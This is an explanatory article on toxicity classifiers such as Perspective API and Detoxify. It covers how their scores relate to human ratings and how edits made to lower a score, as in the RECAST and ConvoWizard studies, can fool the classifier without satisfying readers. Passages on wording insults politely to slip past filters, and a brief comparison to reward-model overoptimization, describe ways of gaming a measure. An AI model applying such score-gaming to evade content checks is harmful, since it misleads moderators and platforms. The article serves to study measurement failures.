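# Toxicity scores and human judgement when text is edited to score low

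## What does a toxicity score measure, and what do human ratings measure?

A toxicity classifier is a program that reads text and returns a toxicity score, a number usually between 0 and 1 that is meant to predict whether people would call the text toxic. News sites, social platforms and developers of language models use these scores because they handle more text than staff could read. The best-known classifier is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, opened in 2017. Jigsaw will shut it down on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Publishers such as the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems.

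The toxicity score is a proxy, measured in place of human-rated toxicity, which is what matters. Human-rated toxicity is the average or majority answer when several people read a text and answer a fixed question about it. The two measures usually rise and fall together, but they can diverge when somebody edits a text to lower its score. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it. The measurement gap is the difference between the change in the score and the change in human-rated toxicity after such an edit.

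None of the people who rated the news-site comment "You're lecturing a fence post" called it toxic. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5, a large language model, to label the same comment, and it labelled the comment toxic. When they changed the pronoun to make "They're lecturing a fence post", the model labelled it not toxic. The model's labels suggest that the edit made a toxic comment harmless. Nobody rated the edited version, but the original's human toxicity rating was already zero and could not have gone lower, so the whole apparent improvement is a gap between the model's labels and human ratings.

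Most cases are less clean than this one, because the score is seldom a plain yes or no and the raters are seldom unanimous.

### From comments to a threshold

Building a toxicity classifier starts with collecting comments. Much of the field has used two collections that Jigsaw released. One contains discussions among Wikipedia's editors, and the other, Civil Comments, is an archive of about two million comments from news sites.

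In Civil Comments, each rater saw a comment by itself, without the comment it answered, and picked one of four labels. "Very toxic" meant very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful, and very likely to make the rater leave a discussion. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and somewhat likely to make the rater leave. The other labels were "hard to say" and "not toxic". Almost 9,000 people took part, usually 3 to 10 per comment, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. In the reply threads that Yue and Vance rebuilt from the archive, two-thirds of the comments had exactly four raters. Each comment's human rating is the share of its raters who chose either of the toxic labels, so three votes out of four give 0.75.

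A model then learns to predict that share from the text. Jigsaw has not published every detail of how it trained Perspective, but Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, describe a classifier of the same type, which they trained on Civil Comments. They started with BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English, and adjusted it until its output p came close to the raters' share f. The standard training penalty is −f·log(p) − (1−f)·log(1−p), which is smallest when p equals f. For a comment that split its raters evenly, the best output is 0.5, and a confident answer in either direction gets a larger penalty. No single comment has much influence, because the model has to give similar texts similar scores. Its score for a text is roughly the average verdict on comments that use similar words in a similar order.

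This works well on comments like those in the training data. In *RECAST*, Wright, Shaikh and colleagues (2021) adapted BERT to Wikipedia comments in the same way, and a model of this kind ranks a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one about 98 times in 100. But it is easy to find sentences that it scores wrongly. The model in their study gave a participant's coarse declaration of love for a friend a score of 100%, and gave "I genuinely hope you just don't wake up tomorrow" 2%. The first sentence contains a word that usually accompanies an insult, while the second contains no such word. Perspective has had the same problem with words for identities. Hartmann and colleagues note that it rated "I am a gay man" as toxic in Jigsaw's own early tests.

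To classify texts by their toxicity scores, a system needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a text as toxic. Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for comment sections, by default rejects comments that score above 0.8. Any threshold leaves some false positives, which are flagged texts that people call non-toxic, and some false negatives, which are unflagged texts that people call toxic.

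Yue and Vance give the error rates of Detoxify, an open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data, over 1.25 million news comments. Of every 1,000 comments, 76 were called toxic by at least half of the raters. With the threshold at 0.6, Detoxify catches 26 of those 76, misses 50, and wrongly flags 11 harmless comments. Lowering the threshold until Detoxify flags as many comments as the raters did increases the catches to 41 and reduces the misses to 35, but raises the wrong flags to 35. Conversation AI, the research effort behind Perspective, advised against using the tool for automated moderation because its models made too many errors, and suggested using it to help human moderators choose what to review. By default, the Coral add-on moderates automatically, contrary to this advice.

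### Why 0.9 is not "more toxic" than 0.6

A toxicity score measures how likely readers are to see a text as toxic, though people easily mistake it for a measure of severity. Perspective's documentation, as quoted by a user on GitHub, gives the example "You are an idiot", for which a score of 0.8 would indicate that 8 in 10 people see the comment as toxic. Welbl and colleagues add that a text scored 0.7 is no more severe than one scored 0.5, because the higher score reflects only the classifier's greater confidence that the text is toxic. A playground insult can score 0.9 because almost every reader would recognise it, while a politely worded threat can score 0.6 because some readers would miss it. This follows from the training data, which use the share of raters who called a comment toxic and count "toxic" and "very toxic" votes alike. An edit that lowers a comment's score from 0.9 to 0.6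 has therefore, at best, changed the minds of three readers in ten, which does not mean the comment is a third milder.

The scores can be read in terms of people only if they are calibrated, meaning that raters judge 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 to be toxic. Welbl and colleagues describe Perspective's scores as calibrated, but Hartmann and colleagues say that they correspond to no real-world quantity, because Jigsaw normalised them on a set in which half of the comments were toxic. On almost any real site, toxic comments are a small minority.

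Both statements can be true, as a little arithmetic shows. Suppose a score s is exactly right for the even mix. On a site where a fraction b of the comments is toxic, and where toxic and non-toxic comments otherwise look as they did in the mix, the probability that the comment is toxic becomes

sb / (sb + (1 − s)(1 − b)).

When b is 7.6%, as in the news comments above, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of 0.43, and a score of 0.7 corresponds to a probability of 0.16.

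Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, measured something close to this. Five trained annotators labelled 1,000 tweets addressed to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election, sampled evenly across the range of Perspective scores. A tweet scoring about 0.7 had only a 0.2 probability of being labelled toxic. Fitting a corrected scale reduced the average squared error on held-out tweets from 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 every time, to 0.06. The original scores already ranked the tweets well, with a toxic tweet outscoring a non-toxic one in 90% of pairs. Some of the mismatch may come from unusually lenient annotators, and the sample covers only tweets from one election, but the result fits the arithmetic. Hartmann and colleagues seem right about how to read the score on a particular site, and Welbl and colleagues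 about what Jigsaw intended it to mean.

When text is edited, a skewed scale can by itself produce a gap between the change in score and the change in human judgement. If an edit lowers a comment's score from 0.9 to 0.3 on the same news site, the formula gives a drop from 0.43 to 0.03 in the probability that people call it toxic. The score falls by 0.6 and the probability by 0.4, even though the classifier made no mistake about either version. Anyone comparing raw averages therefore has to recalibrate first, and has to score both versions with the same model. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without announcing every update. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), cited by Hartmann and colleagues, used a later version to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of text openings, and found that the number counted as toxic fell by 49% although the texts had not changed.

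Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* publicly defines toxicity as "a rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment" that is also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues report that Jigsaw's instructions to raters joined these two conditions with an "or", so either was enough. Rude banter between regulars that was unlikely to drive anybody off would then count as toxic in the training data but not under the definition. This criticism applies less well to the Civil Comments labels, which, as Yue and Vance reproduce them, require both conditions but refer to what would make "you" leave rather than "someone".

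No one checked whether people left the conversation, either. In an experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues (2025), which Hartmann and colleagues cite, removing toxic content from social media feeds made people spend less time on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that toxicity drives readers away. Human ratings record what people think of a text, but neither the ratings nor the toxicity score measures the text's effect on a conversation.

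### How far raters agree

Human ratings are measurements too, and fairly rough ones. Inter-rater agreement is how much more often than chance different people give the same text the same rating. The usual statistic, kappa, is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the largest value that difference could take (1 minus the chance agreement). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The correction matters because toxicity is rare. Two raters who each label 8% of comments toxic at random will still agree on about 85% of all comments.

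For toxicity, kappa is usually well below 1. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.37, even though they had at least six weeks' experience of labelling hateful content and two further weeks of training. The most lenient annotator marked 12 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, and the strictest marked 103. Welbl and colleagues, whose raters judged text from language models, got 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, a closely related measure. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021) report a much higher kappa of 0.84 in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, where raters agreed in 92% of pairs. But their version of kappa assumes chance agreement is one half, however rarely raters vote "toxic". The two random raters above would score 0.71 by that formula, so the lower figures are a better guide.

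With so few raters per comment, whether a comment is labelled toxic depends partly on which raters happen to see it. Suppose 30% of all readers would call a comment toxic. If four randomly chosen readers rate it and two votes are enough to label it toxic, it will get that label about 35% of the time. With ten raters and a threshold of five votes, the figure is still 15%. An unedited comment can therefore change from toxic to non-toxic between two rounds of rating.

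Such accidents cancel out over many comments, unless the researchers picked the comments because they had been rated toxic in an earlier round. Some of those comments will have been rated toxic by chance, so the second round's toxicity ratings will be lower on average whether or not the comments are edited. Wright and colleagues started from comments that already carried a toxic label or sat behind Twitter's warning about offensive replies, and a sizeable minority of their new raters did not find the unedited originals toxic. To attribute a fall in human-rated toxicity to an edit, researchers need new ratings of the originals from the same people who rate the edited versions.

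### Who rates, and what they have read

Chance explains only part of the disagreement between raters. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*. They found that LGBTQ+ people and young adults, groups with a history of being harassed, were more likely than others to flag a random comment from Reddit, Twitter or 4chan as toxic, as were people who had been harassed themselves. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues found that raters' identities significantly affected how they rated comments that touch on identity. Hartmann and colleagues, citing Sap and colleagues' *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022) among other work, write that raters' beliefs also matter in borderline cases.

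Jigsaw did not document its raters' demographics or beliefs. Perspective flags African-American English more often than it should. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders can measure this but cannot tell whether it comes from the raters, their instructions or the texts they rated. Averaging ratings also hides differences between groups of readers. If an edit satisfies one group and leaves another as offended as before, the average shows a moderate improvement, which describes neither group's reaction.

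Context may change the ratings even more. Xenos and colleagues took 10,000 posts from Civil Comments, which the original raters had seen in isolation, and showed each one to five new raters together with the comment before it. Yue and Vance counted the results for the 9,903 posts that they could place as replies in a thread. The original raters had called 7.2% of these posts toxic, while the raters who saw the preceding comment called 1.2% toxic. In one example from Xenos and colleagues, "Keep the hell out" looks hostile on its own but is an answer to a question about the title of a film. Context can also make a post seem more toxic. The share of raters who found "oh Chuckie you are such a tattle tale" toxic rose from 37% to 80% when raters could see the comment it replied to. Over the whole set, the share of raters who found a post toxic fell for about 24% of the posts, rose for about 10%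 and stayed the same for the rest.

Part of the sixfold difference may come from the raters rather than the context, because the second group were different people, working later, whom Xenos and colleagues had selected for high accuracy. An earlier and smaller comparison points in the opposite direction. Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 Wikipedia comments to one group with the preceding comment and the discussion's title, and to another group without them. The group with context rated 9 comments as more toxic and 4 as less toxic than the other group did. Thirteen comments are too few to establish a trend, but they are a reason not to assume that context always lowers toxicity ratings.

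Perspective was trained on ratings made without context, and it is usually given only the comment to score. Its score therefore predicts how readers would judge the comment on its own, though most people read a reply as part of a thread. Xenos and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with ratings from people who had seen the preceding comment, and found larger errors on posts where context mattered more. The error shrank but did not disappear when Perspective was also given the preceding comment. Two studies of the same edited replies could report different gaps between scores and human ratings just because only one of them showed its raters the thread.

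### "The human judgement" when people disagree

Researchers have to choose what counts as "the human judgement" of a comment. It can be the share of a large and mixed group who would call the comment toxic, which is what the score is supposed to predict. It can also be the majority verdict, which is simpler to use but treats 5 votes in 10 the same as 10 in 10. A platform might reasonably care more about the judgement of the people a comment is aimed at, or of its own moderators, who have read the thread and know the rules. None of these is more correct than the others. A measurement gap is always relative to one of them, and it is meaningful only if the question, the kind of rater and the amount of context stay the same before and after the edit.

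Disagreement between a classifier and human raters also needs a baseline, because raters disagree with each other. For each comment, Yue and Vance picked one rater at random and compared that person's judgement with the majority judgement of the others. They evaluated the classifiers in a similar way.

| Who or what labels the comments | Agreement with the majority (kappa) | Toxic comments caught | Non-toxic comments wrongly flagged |
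|---|---|---|---|
| One rater, against the other raters | 0.43 | 59.5% | 6.5% |
| Detoxify, threshold at 0.6 | 0.44 | 34.8% | 1.2% |
| Detoxify, flagging as many comments as the raters | 0.50 | 54.2% | 3.8% |

A single human rater misses about 40% of the comments that most of the other raters call toxic. On unedited comments, Detoxify agrees with the majority at least as well as a single rater does. The comparison is slightly unfair to the rater, whose majority is noisier because it is drawn from fewer people, but the order of magnitude is clear. A disagreement between a score and the majority about an edited comment proves little by itself, since a human rater from the same pool would often disagree with the majority too.

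A rater's disagreements go in both directions, so a good part of them averages out over enough comments. A measurement gap does not average out, because the score falls further than the ratings in comment after comment. It is therefore better to compare how far the classifier's verdicts shift when some feature of the text changes with how far a single rater's verdicts shift with the same feature. Yue and Vance made this comparison for the word "you" and its relatives. They set Detoxify to flag as many comments as the raters did. Among comments that the majority called non-toxic, it wrongly flagged 2.6% of those without such a word and 8.4% of those with four or more. The single raters' false positives also rose, from 5.9% to 10.0%, so about four of the nearly six percentage points in Detoxify's rise have a counterpart in the raters. Only the other two count against the classifier as possible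 evidence that it confuses addressing people with attacking them.

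## What happened when people edited comments to lower a classifier's score?

That comparison used unedited comments. Wright and colleagues tested whether a score still agrees with readers after people edit comments with the score in view. Writers edited comments with and without RECAST, a web tool the team had built to show people why a classifier flags their text, and other people rated the results. Writers got lower toxicity scores with RECAST than without it, but raters called the RECAST edits toxic more often than the unaided ones. This is the most direct test so far, though parts of it are weaker than this summary suggests.

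### A spellchecker for toxicity

Wright and colleagues designed RECAST for people whose comments have been caught by an automated filter. They first surveyed 100 American social media users. Among those who had a post removed, 52% said they often or always got feedback when a human removed it, and 36% said the same about removals by automated systems. Some respondents said something like autocorrect would help, and RECAST looks much like that.

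A writer types or pastes a comment into a box. A bar above the box shows the toxicity score, from 0 to 100, and moves as the text changes. Each word has an underline, which is darker when the classifier gives the word more weight. Some words also have a yellow highlight, and hovering over one opens a list of replacements. The writer can accept a replacement, delete the word, or type something else.

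The weights come from BERT's attention values, which control how much the model draws on each word as it processes the text. They are only a rough guide to what drives a score. Wright and colleagues compared them with a slower, more principled method on 50 comments whose toxic words they had marked themselves. Both methods overlapped with their marks by nearly 90%, on a lenient measure that counts two lists of words as a perfect match if the longer list contains every word in the shorter one. The attention values took a tenth of a second to compute, while the other method took almost two seconds, which is too slow for a live display.

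The tool gets replacement words from two sources. It takes the ten nearest neighbours of the original word in GloVe, a collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts are close together. It also hides the original word in the comment and uses a BERT language model to predict the 20 most likely words for the gap. Neither method guarantees a synonym, because a word's neighbours in GloVe can include its opposite, and a word that fits the gap can change the meaning of the sentence.

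RECAST then discards any candidate word that scores above 0.4 on its own or fails to lower the score of the whole comment. Wright and colleagues describe these rules as a safeguard against misuse and write that no replacement can make the result worse. But the classifier does all the filtering, so "worse" can only mean a higher score, and an offensive word that the classifier fails to recognise can stay on the list. Wright, Shaikh and colleagues acknowledge on the project's own page, *An Interactive System to Understand End-User Recourse and Interpretability*, that RECAST sometimes recommends wording that people label toxic and the model does not detect. They released the code but send the trained model only to people who first agree not to use it to get around filters.

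The classifier is a BERT model fine-tuned on 312,735 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which Jigsaw released for a public competition in 2017. Wright and colleagues chose this data so that their model could stand in for Perspective. They report a ROC-AUC of 0.982, which is the share of toxic and non-toxic pairs in which the model scores the toxic comment higher. Guessing would give 0.5, and the competition's leading entry, a large combination of models, reached 0.989.

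The figure is impressive, but it describes Wikipedia comments written without a classifier in mind. It is also weak evidence of how the model processes text, since logistic regression, a much simpler method that typically adds up a weight for each word or short phrase, scored 0.963 in the same competition. Vocabulary alone is evidently enough to put most of these pairs in the right order.

### Fifty writers and nine comments

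For the first stage, Wright and colleagues recruited 50 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person edited four comments in an ordinary text box, watched a video about RECAST's features, and then edited four more with RECAST. Comments were randomly assigned to the two halves.

The comments came from a pool of only nine. Five were Wikipedia comments from the classifier's own data set, all labelled toxic, and four were Twitter replies from May 2020 that the site had hidden behind its offensive-content warning. They range from a profane tirade against Elon Musk to a football fan's mild "Lol what rubbish! Yes I think you're the only one mate." Another reads "Would you both shut up, you don't run wikipedia, especially a stupid kid." The writers also saw the real thread for Twitter replies, where there was one, and a situation the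 researchers had made up for Wikipedia comments, such as an exhausted editor losing patience with two newcomers.

In the second stage, 1,458 participants on the same marketplace rated the edited comments. Each saw an original comment with its context and two edits of it, one made with RECAST and one without, in random order and without being told which was which. They rated how toxic they found each of the three texts on a five-point scale, and judged how well each edit kept the content and intent of the original. Three people rated each set of three texts, for a total of 486 sets.

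It helps that the same people rated the originals and the edits. Comparing two kinds of edit also avoids the calibration problem, because a stretched scale would distort both. However, raters saw all three versions side by side, while an ordinary reader sees only the posted version. A direct comparison probably makes people more sensitive to small differences in tone.

### Lower scores and worse ratings

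The classifier still labelled 9.9% (±2.6) of the unaided edits toxic, but only 2.4% (±1.4) of the edits made with RECAST. Wright and colleagues do not say what threshold they used. Judged by the classifier, RECAST cut the share of failed edits to about a quarter of the unaided rate.

Unlike the classifier, the raters agreed more often that a text was toxic when its writer had used RECAST. The paper shows the percentages only in a chart, so its text gives no figure for the measurement gap. The paper also reports that editing with RECAST did not reliably lower human-rated toxicity, especially for the most toxic originals.

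Raters judged that the general meaning had survived in about 60% of cases, both with RECAST and without it. That is not a high figure, but the similarity is evidence that the unaided writers did not make their comments pleasant by discarding the content.

The two conditions also differed in how much an edited comment's toxicity depended on the original's. Wright and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the edits rank in the same order as the originals and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With RECAST, tau was 0.15, so the more toxic comments tended slightly to remain more toxic than the others after editing. Without it, tau was −0.03, essentially no relationship. Unaided writers often turned a very toxic comment into a harmless one, but they also made some comments worse. This happened less with RECAST, which Wright and colleagues count as a benefit of the tool.

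Some of the worsening is probably a statistical artifact, because the originals with the lowest ratings got them partly by chance, and their ratings will tend to rise whatever the writer does. Nobody can make the football fan's reply much milder, either. Tau is also strangely close to zero, given that the same people rated the original and both edits. A rater's strictness or leniency should shift all three ratings in the same direction, which would push tau above zero in both conditions. This did not happen without RECAST, perhaps because the ratings were noisy or because raters judged each edit by contrast with the original beside it.

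Still, the pattern fits the way the tool works. Wright and colleagues expected that a live score might encourage "hill-climbing", in which a writer makes a series of small changes and keeps those that lower the score. A writer with an ordinary text box has nothing to click on, and may well delete the insult and start the sentence again. The experiment was not designed to answer the more general question of why small changes can lower a classifier's score without satisfying a reader.

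### What the writers worked out

Of the 50 writers, 78% found RECAST easy to use, 70% said it helped to reduce a comment's toxicity, and 80% said it helped them understand how the classifier labels comments. The 70% is weak evidence that the edits made comments less toxic, because the score was the only feedback on toxicity that the writers received, and writers can believe they have improved a comment when outside readers disagree. An earlier pilot by Wright and colleagues has the same weakness. In it, 18 people rated how useful the tool was for reducing toxicity. The average was 4.4 out of 5 among those who had it and 3.6 in a control group.

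Many of the writers noticed that the classifier reacted to particular words more than to the overall sentiment. "I think slang words and curse words are flagged more than negative opinions," one wrote. Another had worked out that it also flags words that often appear near offensive ones. The writer who had tested the two sentences quoted earlier, one affectionate (100%) and one hostile (2%), observed that "You can write terrible things in cordial proper language", and kind things in crude language.

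The same writer had trouble with the task itself: "In many cases I couldn't make something not toxic without changing the entire premise". By this account, some comments were hostile because of what they said, and rewording them could not remove the hostility. If so, raters would still call these comments toxic after an edit that lowered the score but kept the premise.

Within one short session, a person recruited for a small online task had found a false positive and a false negative, and understood what they had in common. Wright and colleagues point out that this knowledge helps people whose slang or dialect the classifier wrongly flags, who can then rephrase their comments or complain and give an example. It would be just as useful to someone who wants to insult people in polite language.

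### How solid is the finding?

Every writer used RECAST second. Practice may have had an effect, but it would have made the later edits better, and the raters thought they were worse. Fatigue is harder to rule out. Before using the tool, the writers had already reworked four hostile comments for a small fee and watched a video, and accepting a suggested word takes less effort than rewriting a sentence. Demand effects, where participants do what they think the researchers want, could also matter. After watching a video about a tool that displays a score, writers might have thought their job was to lower it. *In-Browser Human-AI Co-Writing for Counterspeech* (2026), which compared people's replies to hate speech with and without AI help, also used a fixed order and lists practice, memory and demand effects as possible distortions. Having half of the writers start with RECAST would have reduced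 most of these problems.

A more serious problem with applying the result is that RECAST gave writers the live score and the suggested words together. A writer who ignored the score and always accepted the top suggestion would still have lowered it, because every suggestion had already passed the classifier. The finding might therefore reflect writers trying to lower the score, or it might reflect suggestions screened by a flawed classifier, and these problems call for different remedies. It is also unclear how well the finding applies to a site that shows commenters a warning but doesn't suggest words. Separating the two effects would take at least two more groups of writers, one with only the score and one with only the suggestions.

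The writers were also editing other people's comments. Wright and colleagues chose this so that everyone would work on the same texts, which makes the edits easier to compare. But someone who has just lost an argument cares what their reply says and may resist softening it. A paid stranger who is less attached to the comment may be more willing to drop the hostile part, or less interested in finding a good way to put it. It is hard to guess which of these effects matters more.

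The reported error margins look too narrow. The usual formula for the margin on a percentage is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share and n is the number of independent observations. A margin of 2.6 points on 9.9% implies that n is around 500, so Wright and colleagues seem to have treated the 486 sets as 486 separate edits. But 50 writers who make four edits each produce at most 200 edits per condition. Many edits must have appeared in more than one set, and classifying the same text again adds no information. With n at 200, the margins grow to about ±4.1 and ±2.1 points, and they should be wider still because edits by the same person are likely to resemble each other.

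The difference in scores remains after this correction, at roughly 5 failed edits out of 200 compared with 20. The raters' verdicts need a similar but smaller correction, because a new rater adds some new information about a text that has already been rated. It is unclear whether their preference for the unaided edits would still be distinguishable from chance.

Wright and colleagues report a p-value greater than 1 for the tau of −0.03, which is impossible because a p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no real relationship. It is probably a misprint for "greater than 0.1", since a tau of −0.03 across 486 sets would give a p-value of roughly 0.3. The error doesn't affect any important conclusion, but it is a reason not to rely on the finer details of the analysis.

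These problems cast more doubt on the claim that RECAST made people's edits more toxic in the eyes of readers than on the claim that its better scores overstated what readers got from it. The first claim depends on the raters' preference being real and not caused by fatigue, and the evidence for that is modest. The second looks fairly safe, at least for these nine comments and this classifier. For it to be wrong, the raters would have had to favour the RECAST edits by something like the 7.5 percentage points that separate the classifier's results, and they leaned the other way. Wright and colleagues used only their own classifier. Scoring the edits with a second one would have shown whether the writers had found weaknesses specific to one model or weaknesses that many models share.

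### From an editing task to the future of discussion

Wright and colleagues argue that as more platforms filter comments automatically, people will adapt their language to the filters, with or without a tool like RECAST, because only comments that pass will be visible. If the filters' standards differ from those of readers, toxicity as people judge it may increase. The researchers call this a troubling trend that needs further study.

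The experiment supports one step of that argument, that people who can see a score can lower it without pleasing readers. It did not test the other steps. Participants did not post anything, face an audience or return later having learned from a rejected comment, and Wright and colleagues say they could not assess long-term effects. Most people who encounter a filter also never see the score, so they would have to work out what it blocks from rejections alone, which is much slower.

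The comparison is also the wrong one for predicting how a filter would change a whole platform's language. Both conditions asked people to make a comment less toxic, and the study compared the resulting edits. On a site without a filter, someone who writes a nasty comment will usually just post it, so even a mediocre edit could be an improvement. The relevant comparison is between the RECAST edits and the untouched originals, and Wright and colleagues report only that the improvement was not reliable. They describe their work as the first large-scale quantitative evaluation of its kind, which is fair given the number of raters, but nine comments are very few for such a prediction.

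### Nobody has repeated it

No published study appears to have replicated the RECAST experiment, although its code and all nine comments are public. Several later studies have people revise comments with a classifier's help, and some fix one or another of RECAST's weaknesses, but none compares a toxicity score with outside ratings of the edited text.

Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022), in *Thread With Caution*, came closest. They built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit. Its model estimates the risk that the next comment in a conversation will be uncivil, which is related to toxicity but distinct from it. As someone drafts a reply, the extension updates the estimate every five seconds and shows a red background if the draft raises the risk, or a green one if it lowers the risk in a conversation that was already tense. It does not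 suggest wording. Participants wrote their own replies in real arguments, and in the main phase the extension switched itself on or off at random for each discussion. This design avoids the problems of a fixed order, borrowed comments, and scores combined with suggestions.

Chang and colleagues compared 334 pairs of replies, each pair written by the same person in conversations of similar risk. In tense conversations, the estimated risk tended to rise as people wrote with the extension off (a correlation of 0.05 between time and risk) and to fall with it on (−0.06). The effects were tiny, and only 14 people completed the randomised phase. But the participants' remarks leave little doubt that some of them were rewording replies to change what the display showed. "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange," one said. Another avoided words that the program seemed to react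 to, whether or not the message was confrontational. This participant gave "you" as an example of a word that could be cut without changing the substance, which is the same edit as in the comment about lecturing a fence post.

Other changes look less superficial. In tense conversations, 20.4% of sentences were questions with the extension on, compared with 15.3% with it off, and asking an opponent a question may well be friendlier. We don't know whether the opponents thought so, because Chang and colleagues measured risk with the same model that coloured the display and did not ask outside readers to rate the replies.

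A larger and more recent experiment on intellectual humility, meaning a willingness to admit the limits of one's own knowledge, has the same circularity. D'Alonzo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Enhancing Intellectual Humility in Online Political Discourse*, had 355 people discuss abortion, climate change or immigration with AI agents on a mock social network. For about half of them, GPT-4.1, a large language model, checked each comment for humility. If a comment did not qualify, its writer received advice and a suggested rewording, and could revise the comment or post it unchanged. On a scale from −1 (arrogant) to 1 (humble), this group's comments averaged about 0.25 higher than the others. The same GPT-4.1 classifier produced these scores and decided which comments needed revising.

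D'Alonzo and colleagues checked their classifier against human judgement on 359 Reddit posts written without its guidance. It labelled as neutral around 40% of the humble posts and around 40% of the arrogant ones, so they argue that the true effect is probably larger than the one they measured. The argument holds if the classifier makes the same errors on comments people revised to meet its standard as on unrevised ones. RECAST gives reason to doubt that it does, and a few hundred human ratings of the revised comments would have settled the question.

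Studies of other tools provide less evidence on this question. *ToxVis* (Gunturi, Ding and Rho, 2023) describes a display that highlights the words behind a hate-speech label, but reports no editing experiment. In *DeMod* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), 35 users of the Chinese platform Weibo tried a ChatGPT-based tool that flags and rewrites posts for a week and rated it themselves. Most were satisfied, though some complained that it turned a critical post into a neutral or even a positive one.

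*Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (2024) collected 727 judgements from 157 outside judges on pairs of comments, some written by people alone and some with a language model's help. The judges picked the more constructive comment in each pair, which doesn't show whether either was toxic.

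## Why can a score stop tracking human judgement once text is written to lower it?

Wright and colleagues attribute their result to Goodhart's law. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities.

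Neither wording explains why the failure happens. The cause matters for toxicity scores because some causes would make almost every edited comment's score misleading, while others would do little harm.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the regressional variant, the measure equals the true quantity plus random error. Picking the text with the lowest score selects for both low toxicity and errors that lower the score, so the chosen text is usually more toxic than its score indicates. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to drafting basketball players by height alone and calls it the easiest variant to correct, since anyone who knows how large the errors are can adjust for them.

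A calibrated toxicity score already includes that discount, so the low-scoring comments a moderator picks out will be, on average, as toxic as their scores indicate. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this variant doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law was about. The objection is reasonable, because picking comments by their scores doesn't make the score any noisier than it already was. But the discount is correct only for texts like those in the calibration set, and edited comments may not be like them.

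The extremal variant occurs when people push a measure into a region where the old relationship no longer holds, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds beyond its design limit. Toxicity scores near 0 are common, since most comments on a news site are harmless, but they are unusual for comments that started as attacks. Low scores in the training data mostly went with harmless remarks, but an edited comment with the same score may still be an insult in milder words.

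In the causal variant, someone changes the measure without changing what made it informative. Angry writers tend to swear and to say hurtful things, so swearing predicts hurtful comments. Deleting the swear word, however, leaves the hurtful part in place. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a parallel example from language models. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, but selecting answers for length produces longer answers that are no better. Toxicity is a less clear case, because some readers object to the swear word itself and will prefer the comment without it.

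The adversarial variant covers people who want to keep posting abuse and deliberately write it so that the filter lets it through.

### Ten rewrites of one comment

Developers usually test a toxicity classifier on many unrelated comments, where it has to separate threats from remarks about the weather. A writer who is editing needs something harder, namely to know which of several versions of the same annoyed remark readers will mind least. What matters is the correlation between score and human rating among possible edits of one comment. (A correlation is 1 when two quantities rise and fall in perfect proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to fall as the other rises.)

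A high correlation between scores and ratings across different comments is weak evidence that the two also correlate among rewrites of the same comment. Suppose researchers pool ten rewrites each of many comments, and nine-tenths of the variation in both scores and ratings comes from differences between the original comments. If the correlation between originals is 0.9 and the correlation among rewrites of the same comment is 0.2, the pooled correlation is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. Raising the correlation among rewrites to 0.8 only increases the pooled correlation to 0.89. Both figures are high, so a reader of the evaluation could hardly tell from them whether the classifier helps writers.

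*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) has data that could help to separate differences between sentences from differences between rewrites of the same sentence. In nine languages, up to 20 detoxification systems rewrote the same 100 toxic sentences, and native speakers judged whether the original or the rewrite was more toxic, or neither. But the paper reports correlations computed across all the outputs in a language, which mixes the two kinds of difference. It does propose measuring each rewrite's score relative to its original, because the final score alone ignores how toxic the sentence was to begin with.

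Suppose a writer drafts ten rewrites of a comment and posts the one with the lowest score. If the scores of possible rewrites follow a bell curve, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) below the mean. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the general rule for best-of-N selection, in which a program generates N answers and keeps the best. The best answer's expected advantage over the average answer is the standard deviation times a number that depends only on N. That number grows slowly, from 1.54 for ten answers to 2.51 for a hundred.

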